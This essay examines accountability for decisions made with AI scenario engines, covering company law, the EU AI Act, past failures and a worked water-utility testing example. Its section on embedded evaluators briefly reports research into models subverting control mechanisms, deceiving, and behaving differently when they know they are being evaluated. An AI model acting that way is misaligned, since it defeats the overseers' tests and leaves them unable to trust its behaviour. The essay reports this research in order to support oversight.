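People can lose the power to overrule an AI engine in practice, even if the rules don't change. Suppose a manager thinks the engine's plan has a 50% chance of success and another plan has a 60% chance. If the manager overrules the engine and the other plan fails, colleagues will certainly blame the manager. If the manager follows the engine and its plan fails, colleagues will blame the manager only half the time, because the engine will take some of the blame. Overruling the engine therefore carries a 40% chance of blame and following it only 25%, so a manager who wants to avoid blame will choose the plan they think is worse. These numbers are invented, but the incentive is probably common.

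Directors have a harder time understanding a forecast when a machine-learning system produces it. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, imagines a board that wants to know what price its company's shares would fetch on the stock market. Traditionally, analysts compare the profitability and share prices of similar listed companies and fit a line to the data. Directors can see which companies the analysts chose and object to them. A machine-learning system finds its own predictors, which might include the hours of sunshine or the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. Its forecast may well be better, but directors may not know which predictors mattered or whether they will still work next year.

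Language models can give reasons for their recommendations, but that does not solve this problem. The experiment by Bertran and colleagues showed that the models can argue well for opposite conclusions, so a director can read a convincing explanation and still not know why the engine ranked a plan first.

The duty to explain stays with people, since nobody can sack or fine a program. But several people may each be able to explain only a small part of the decision. One company trained the model, another built it into a planning tool, an analyst worded the request, and an executive approved the result, so each can truthfully say that the decisive step happened elsewhere.

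A complete accountability gap should be rare, however, because somebody chose to buy the engine, set its objective and decided how long people would have to review its plans. They could have chosen differently, and they could have asked how the system worked. More often, responsibility lies with people who acted earlier and who may be more senior than the person who approved the plan.

### What a human signature restores

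Organisations often respond by requiring a person to approve each recommendation. A signature does identify who must explain the decision, but it gives the signer no extra power or knowledge:

| Condition | What a signature changes | What the signer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power to decide otherwise | Nothing | Time, a workable alternative and support for refusing |
| Understanding | Nothing directly | The main assumptions, and someone who can answer questions about them |
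| Duty to explain | Names the person who owes the explanation | A court, parliament or board entitled to demand it |

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became unreliable, leaving the pilots to handle a situation they had rarely practised.

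The operators in Elish's examples had minutes to act. A board that spends six weeks on a strategy has a much weaker excuse, and directors who know they must sign may ask better questions. Requiring a signature can therefore do some good when the signer has time and can refuse, but it mainly determines who gets the blame when the signer has neither the time nor the power to refuse.

### Is an AI system an adviser?

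Company law has long dealt with directors who rely on other people's judgement. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a human being (a "natural person"). Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reports from "any other person", if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

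The good-faith test is undemanding. Alexandros Rokas explains in *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that directors need not investigate an expert's report. They lose the protection if they know the advice is wrong or accept only favourable advice. By that reasoning, a board that reran an engine until it produced the plan the directors wanted should lose the protection too, although proving this would require a record of the earlier runs.

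An AI system does not fit the section's wording. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, it is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility, so directors can rely only on the people who use and check it. But if a strategy director copies an engine's ranking into a board paper, the board is relying on an employee's report. The section covers such reports and does not specify how carefully the employee must have checked the ranking.

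Langenbucher compares AI to a technical tool, such as a spreadsheet, and to an expert, and finds that neither comparison works well. Directors do not normally question a spreadsheet, but they can question an expert and follow the reasoning, and German courts expect them to. In one case, a company's executive board had relied on advice from a lawyer on its own supervisory board about a plan that turned out to be illegal. The court held that the executives should have checked for themselves whether the advice was plausible. An engine's output may be difficult to check in that way, especially if the directors asked for it because they had no view of their own.

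British law comes to a similar position. The *Companies Act 2006* requires each director to exercise independent judgment (section 173) and reasonable care, skill and diligence (section 174). AI creates no new duties, according to WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* (2026), but uncritical reliance on it could raise questions under both sections. Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* (2026) expects the tests for reliance on professional advisers to apply by analogy:

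- Did the director have any reason to doubt the advice?
- Was the adviser suited to the task?
- Did the director ask all reasonable questions?
- Was this a subject on which the director could not reasonably have formed a personal view?

For company strategy, the last test will be hard to pass, because forming a view on strategy is a large part of a director's job.

Riley (2026), in *AI and Company Directors*, doubts how well section 174 will work, since directors may struggle to monitor an opaque system and judges may struggle to assess their monitoring. Riley also expects people to keep making strategic decisions while AI takes over routine ones, but an engine can shape a decision that directors formally keep for themselves. Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, reports in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that boards already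 use AI to test strategies, including by modelling scenarios. Bell cites a 2025 survey of 638 directors by the accounting firm PwC, in which 35% said their boards had brought AI into their oversight work.

### Who pays for a bad strategy

Even without section 141(e), Delaware directors seldom pay damages for a bad decision. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who were honest, informed and free of conflicts of interest when they decided. The Delaware Department of State explains that a company's charter can also protect directors from liability for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

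Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company, but they must show that the directors acted in bad faith. Pierluigi Matera argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI leaves this standard unchanged. If a monitoring system misses a risk, the directors received no warning to ignore. But they may be acting in bad faith if they know that the system has stopped issuing alerts while whistleblowers keep complaining, and they do nothing. The argument is untested, since no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk by May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*.

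A Delaware director who follows a poor AI recommendation in good faith is more likely to lose a board seat than to pay damages, since shareholders can usually remove directors without giving a reason. British directors may be less well protected, because some insurers now want to exclude claims arising from any use of AI.

Directors may also get into trouble for not using AI. Helleringer and Möslein argue in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (2025) that as the technology becomes cheaper and more accurate, a board that ignores it may no longer count as reasonably informed. They think directors should typically compare their strategies with an AI's prediction. They make an exception for situations with little relevant data, such as unprecedented geopolitical events, where experience and intuition may be better guides. Boards also most want help from scenarios in these situations.

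If courts adopted this view, directors would have to consult a system they could not safely rely on. Overruling it would create an awkward record, which could make it harder in practice for them to do so. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026), however, calls for directors to document their disagreements with AI recommendations. It argues that courts defer to directors because directors make their own decisions, and that deference makes no sense if software has replaced their judgement. It also warns that paperwork can become a ritual, in which a board proves that it reviewed a system it did not understand.

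### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses all three conditions, but only for some systems. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them.

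These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a new regulation has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most systems in Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses. The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products is now August 2028. The human oversight duties have not changed, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform mainly bought time.

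Most strategic planning tools probably fall outside the list. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Applied to decisions like those in the older cases, it gives an uneven result:

| Use of an AI system | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Deciding which emergency calls get a fire engine first | Yes |
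| Choosing which fire stations to close | Probably not |
| Choosing which employees to dismiss | Yes |
| Choosing which factory to close | Probably not |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Setting a trading desk's risk limit | No |

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act mostly concern decisions about particular individuals or immediate safety. Closing a fire station may affect more people than any single dispatch, but the effect is harder to trace to one person. Montagnani and Passador count "strategic risk management" among the high-risk uses, but Annex III does not list it. They are right that the Act does not directly regulate company boards. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the military planning tools.

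A company can still bring a planning tool within the Act by using it for a different purpose. If managers bought a general engine to compare factories and then used it to select workers for redundancy, the new use would be high-risk. Mills notes that organisations that repurpose a system in this way take on its maker's obligations.

### The West Coast rail franchise

British government practice relies more on naming the people responsible than on classifying systems, partly because of a failed competition for a railway contract. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup had beaten Virgin, the existing operator, in the competition to run trains on the West Coast main line. Virgin went to court. While preparing its defence, the department found serious errors in its own work, and in October it cancelled the competition.

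The errors concerned the department's protection against failed franchises. A train company can win a contract by promising large payments based on optimistic passenger forecasts, then abandon it when the passengers don't come. To discourage this, the department required each bidder's parent company to provide a loan that it would lose if the franchise failed, with a larger loan for a riskier bid. The Laidlaw Inquiry, which reported in December 2012, found that officials had calculated the loans with a model built for another purpose. They also confused figures that allowed for inflation with figures that did not, so the required loans were far too small.

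A committee of officials then set amounts that differed from the model's results, although the published rules gave it no discretion to do so. The officials did not know about the error in the figures they were adjusting, and their changes made the competition less fair. Human intervention is a safeguard only if the people intervening understand the analysis and have the authority to change the result.

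No single official was in charge of the competition from beginning to end. The department suspended three officials when it cancelled the competition, before the inquiry had established who was responsible, and later let them return to work. The National Audit Office put the likely cost to taxpayers at about £50 million or more.

The government then asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review its models. His report, published in March 2013, identified more than 500 models critical to government business. It recommended that each have a single senior responsible owner throughout its life. When ministers received important advice based on a model, its owner was to confirm that users understood its main assumptions and limitations and were using the results appropriately.

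The UK government's AQuA Book, which grew out of the Macpherson review, separates the roles of commissioning, doing, checking and approving analysis. This division suits an AI scenario engine well because the person who commissions the work has to answer for the question, and the question may determine how the engine ranks the options. American bank supervisors similarly suggest that a named executive answer for each use of AI.

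A named owner may still be blamed for failures they had little control over. The owner of a model built inside a department can inspect it and have it corrected, but the owner of a commercial AI system may be unable to inspect it or tell when the supplier has changed it. That owner can reasonably answer for how the department uses the system, but can answer for the system itself only if the supplier provides enough information.

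### The school strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. American lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

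Most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from unnamed officials involved in the unpublished review, whom Bloomberg cited in September. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates this, because AI was only one of the causes they gave and the Pentagon has published no conclusion. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language summary of the same Bloomberg investigation, identifies the AI system as Maven, which Palantir supplies to help American forces find and select targets. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so they do not confirm each other.

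Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That could be true even if officers relied on Maven too heavily, since software can work as intended on old data. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

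A human decision at the end would formally satisfy the first condition, but it is less certain that the person understood the target well enough. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work equally, each could have spent about 14 minutes on a target. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, so this pace is not proof that anyone rushed the decision about the school.

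AI may also have mattered less than reported. An officer working from an old file could have approved the same target without any software. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know how the building got onto the target list, how old the latest image was, what Maven showed about it, and how long the person who approved the strike had to check it.

If the officials' account is right, responsibility also extends well beyond that person, to the more senior people who made the cuts and set the pace of the campaign. They had more time to consider the risks than an officer approving a single target, and according to Erfan, their cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians. Amodei's answer shows a different weakness, because even the chief executive of the company that made the model could not explain its part in the decision. Secrecy may be the reason,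 but the Pentagon controls the investigation's findings and can publish at least some of them.

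## How to test and limit an AI scenario engine

Anyone accountable for a decision needs to know beforehand how far to trust the engine's ranking. The older cases suggest a sequence of checks, each aimed at a failure that occurred in at least one of those cases. The full sequence has no track record, so an organisation that adopts it should also measure whether it works.

An invented water utility shows how the checks fit together. Its town runs short of water in dry summers, and the board wants an AI scenario engine to recommend one of three investments:

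| Investment | Cost over its life | Extra water per day |
|---|---|---|
| Leak repair | £70m | 35 million litres |
| Desalination plant | £120m | 50 million litres |
| Reservoir | £160m | 80 million litres |

### Before the board relies on a ranking

The board first writes down what it has to decide, by when, and who will answer for the result. Here the board must choose by March and the finance director owns the decision, whereas the West Coast rail competition had no single owner. The board also records what would stop it from following the engine. It will not adopt the ranking if more than three of 20 rewordings of the request change the engine's first choice. The limit of three is arbitrary, but setting it in advance makes it harder to bend for a favourite project.

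Next, analysts list 14 assumptions behind the request, including population growth, energy prices and the share of leaks that repair crews can find. They also ask the engine for its own list. Neither list is complete, because nobody has specified how severe a drought the investment should withstand.

The engine then ranks the reservoir first, and an analyst rebuilds that result by hand, much as Keepin did with IIASA's energy supply. This step is for complicated systems whose answers depend on only one or two inputs. The analyst takes the expected shortfall from the utility's last plan, 60 million litres a day, and looks for the cheapest investment that covers it. Only the reservoir is large enough, so the hand calculation matches the engine's ranking. But the old plan assumed a very severe drought, and the analyst copied its figure without asking why.

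The last check before use is to test the engine on past cases it cannot have seen. Nobody could validate the KGB's thresholds this way. A language model may repeat history it has read about, so famous droughts are poor tests. The utility instead uses its own unpublished records and switches off the engine's internet access. For each of 12 earlier leak-repair projects, it gives the engine what staff knew at the start and asks how much water the project would save. The estimates are typically within 10% of the true figure. These results are useful evidence about leak repair but not about reservoirs, because the utility last built one in 1971.

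### Twenty rewordings

People who did not write the original request now write 20 versions meant to ask the same thing. This guards against a ranking that depends on how the request happened to be worded. An engine's answers also vary at random, so the analysts submit the original request another 20 times, unchanged, for comparison. They record every result so that no one can stop at a convenient one.

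| Test (20 runs each) | Reservoir first | Leak repair first | Desalination first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, unchanged | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewordings | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Rewordings that specify a one-in-20-year drought | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Rewordings that specify a one-in-200-year drought | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The first choice changes in 7 of the 20 rewordings but only once when the wording stays the same, so randomness explains little of the difference. The drought mentioned in the engine's explanations may explain more. The six answers that favour leak repair mention a roughly one-in-20-year drought, the one that favours desalination mentions a one-in-50-year drought, and the other 13 mention a one-in-200-year drought.

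The clue needs testing because, as Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model made its decision. A model's visible reasoning is also an incomplete record, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. One test Sun describes is to delete or replace part of the input and measure how much the output changes. The analysts do this by specifying the drought's severity in every version of the request, and the first choice almost stops changing. The original request had left the severity open, and the engine had assumed different severities depending on the wording.

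The analysts then change the objective, because an engine may give no weight to something the board cares about. When they ask for the lowest water bills instead of the best protection from drought, the engine ranks leak repair first every time. The board learns that it has to decide how much drought protection is worth paying for.

The analysts also change the set of options, in case a better one is missing. When they let the engine combine measures, it produces a plan to repair leaks and ban garden watering in severe droughts. The ban would save 25 million litres a day, so the two measures together would cover a shortfall of 60 million litres a day. They would cost £70 million and cause some inconvenience. If the engine had generated hundreds of options, the analysts would also need to adjust the top option's estimated value towards the average.

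Finally, the analysts repeat the tests with a model from another developer. Agreement between the two models would add only a little confidence, since models from different developers share many mistakes. Disagreement is more useful because it gives the analysts something specific to investigate.

### What the board should conclude

By its own rule, the board should not adopt the ranking. Twenty rewordings are a small sample. If they were a random selection of possible wordings, the true rate of change could be from about 18% to 57%. But even the low end is above the board's limit of 15%, or three in 20.

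The board should not read 13 out of 20 as a 65% chance that the reservoir is best. The count measures how steady the engine is when people rephrase the request. If the engine had underestimated the reservoir's cost, it would probably have done so in all 20 versions, and the reservoir could have come first every time for the wrong reason. Treating the runs as votes would also bury the question they exposed, which is how severe a drought to prepare for. The analyst can now redo the hand calculation for each drought:

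| Drought | Daily shortfall | Cheapest single investment that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 30 million litres | Leak repair |
| Once in 50 years | 45 million litres | Desalination plant |
| Once in 200 years | 60 million litres | Reservoir |

This matches the engine's answers, so its reasoning about the three investments was probably sound, but it had been making a policy choice that belonged to the board. The board's main choice is now whether to spend another £90 million on a reservoir to spare customers a watering ban roughly once every 20 to 50 years. The cheaper plan has no margin in the worst drought. If leak repair saved 10% less water than expected, the town would be 3.5 million litres a day short.

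The board should also separate the steps it can reverse from those it can't. It can stop repairing leaks at any time, but it can't easily restore a flooded valley. It could therefore approve the repairs and a ground survey now, and require a second vote before dam construction starts. That vote should draw on the first two years of repair results and a new engineering estimate, since rerunning the same engine would add little.

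Waiting two years also adds a risk, but only about a 1% chance of facing a one-in-200-year drought without the reservoir, and the repairs would reduce the harm.

### After the decision

An engine's forecasts can be overconfident for years if nobody compares them with what happens. The utility should therefore ask for forecasts it can check soon, such as an 80% chance that repairs in one district will save two million litres a day by next December. The utility should then score these forecasts, for instance with the Brier score.

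The utility will need to wait for many results before judging the engine, because a few forecasts prove little. Suppose the engine gives ten independent events an 80% chance each and only six happen. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 12% of the time. If only 30 of 50 such events happen, the chance falls to about one in a thousand, and the utility can conclude that the engine is overconfident. Even a good score applies only to forecasts about the investment the board chose, since nobody will see how the rejected ones would have turned out.

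The utility should also keep a log that outsiders can read, with every request and answer, including discarded runs, and the model's version, the assumptions, the test results and the reasons for the decision. A regulator or a residents' group could then check the analysis, as Keepin did with IIASA's input files. The log also makes it harder to hide that someone reran the engine until it gave the desired answer. If the utility has to remove confidential passages, it should mark where.

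### Does human review catch errors?

Several of these steps rely on people noticing when the engine is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how often people fail to notice. It defines overreliance as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. Overreliance is a behavior, distinct from how much people say they trust the system. In one of the paper's examples, lawyers filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented.

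Ibrahim and colleagues also examined 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. The number of reports involving overreliance grew as people used AI more, and they remained a substantial share of the total. Three language models classified the reports, and one of the researchers checked their ratings. The database can't show how often review fails, because nobody files a report when a reviewer catches a mistake.

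Experiments give a better measure. In a typical one, people answer a question, see the AI's advice and may then revise their answer. For numerical answers, researchers calculate the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a director first values a project at £100 million, then settles on £145 million after seeing the engine's estimate of £160 million, the director has given that estimate a weight of 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, which is overreliance only if the engine was wrong.

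Most of these experiments used older systems that predict a single label. Ibrahim and colleagues found only a few on language models, and those mainly asked people to judge whether statements were true. Strategic advice is harder to study because it may be partly right, and its influence can build up over a long conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about overreliance on language models is generally lacking, and they attribute this partly to poor measurement.

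Experiments have found that some countermeasures, such as showing how uncertain a system is or adding a deliberate pause or extra step, change how much people rely on it. Less reliance is not always better, though, since people also reject good advice.

An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting errors, a method that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend for controlled studies. Suppose the utility gives its reviewers 50 recommendations, ten of which contain a planted mistake, such as a pipe carrying twice its real capacity. They catch four of the ten and wrongly reject eight of the 40 sound ones. If real errors are equally hard to spot and affect 10% of recommendations, the review would have this effect on every 100:

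| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an error | 6 | 4 |
| Sound | 72 | 18 |

This review is worthwhile only if stopping four bad recommendations matters more than losing or delaying 18 good ones, which is probably true for dams but probably not for routine repairs. The utility must remove the planted errors before anyone acts on the recommendations.

Better models may not make reviewers more effective. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that mistakes become harder to notice as they become rarer and the surrounding text becomes more convincing. Total harm could still fall if mistakes became rare enough, but reviewers would be less reliable at catching the ones that remained.

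### The CRAFT principles

For governments, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose five rules for policymaking. They published them in July 2026. The last column applies them to the water utility:

| Principle | Recommended practice | At the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, and keep the ability to work without it | An analyst can redo the main result by hand |
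| Rigour | Check output against original sources and with experts | Hydrologists check the shortfall figures |
| Accountability | Make a specific person answerable for each decision | The finance director answers for the choice |
| Fairness | Find out whom the model has under-represented, and look for other sources | Staff consult residents of the valley |
| Transparency | Disclose the model's role, in more detail when it affects substance | The utility publishes its log |

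Fourie and colleagues hold that accountability is possible only once control and rigour are in place, which is a good reason not to rely on a signature alone. Their fairness principle also covers a failure that rewording tests would miss, since an engine may rank the reservoir first in every version and still fail to account for the people whose homes it would flood.

The principles are recommendations, and the brief reports no trial of them. Their main weakness for scenario engines is in rigour. A policymaker can check a quotation or a budget figure against its source, but no source records how a future drought will unfold. The brief mentions that the same input can produce different outputs, but it does not recommend testing whether a conclusion still holds when the input is reworded, the objective changes or more options are offered.

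### Evaluators inside AI companies

A customer can test an engine's answers but can't see how the developer trained the underlying model. In autumn 2026, two leading developers began giving some outsiders more access than customers have. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's team of six has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

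Their independence has limits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

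NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that the access OpenAI gave assessors fell far short of what it had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

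The terms for publishing outside reviews have improved, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed all of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. Under the new arrangement, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions but can require some redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers at least know that they can't check much of the reasoning.

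The water utility would learn little from these evaluators about its own decision, because they mostly study whether a model is dangerous rather than whether it gives good advice about reservoirs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Neither study covers a planning tool that another company has built on the model with its own instructions and data.

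Evaluators may not help a customer choose between suppliers either. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that companies seldom make structured safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

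Apollo Research reports earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. If an engine answered test questions more carefully than real ones, the utility's tests with reworded questions would make it look more consistent than it is. Customers can hardly investigate this themselves, but evaluators with access to the training process have a better chance.

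### Speed and ritual

For a reservoir, these checks add little delay. The four rows of the rewording table required 80 runs, and an analyst who spent five minutes reading each answer would finish in about seven hours, while the dam would take years to build. Managers may object that checking loses the speed they bought the engine for, but in this case the objection is weak.

The objection is stronger in an emergency such as the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. An organisation that expects emergencies can name the owner, list the assumptions and test past cases in advance, so that only the rewordings have to be tried during the emergency. An officer choosing a weapon within seconds has no time even for those, so in such cases the organisation has to do all its testing beforehand and should narrowly limit what the engine may do without approval. The amount of checking should also depend on the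 stakes. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025), a guide for federally funded research centres in the United States, similarly ties expert involvement to the risk of the task.

The other objection is that checks become a formality, as JPMorgan's model review did. The utility's limit of three changes helps, because it commits the board to a consequence before anyone knows the result. But staff who want the reservoir could write 20 rewordings that barely differ from the original. The rewordings should therefore come from people who don't depend on the project and have the standing to get the request changed, as bank supervisors' idea of effective challenge requires.

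The utility should also count how often the checks change a decision. If they have changed none of the last 30 decisions, the engine may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention, and another round of planted errors would help show which.
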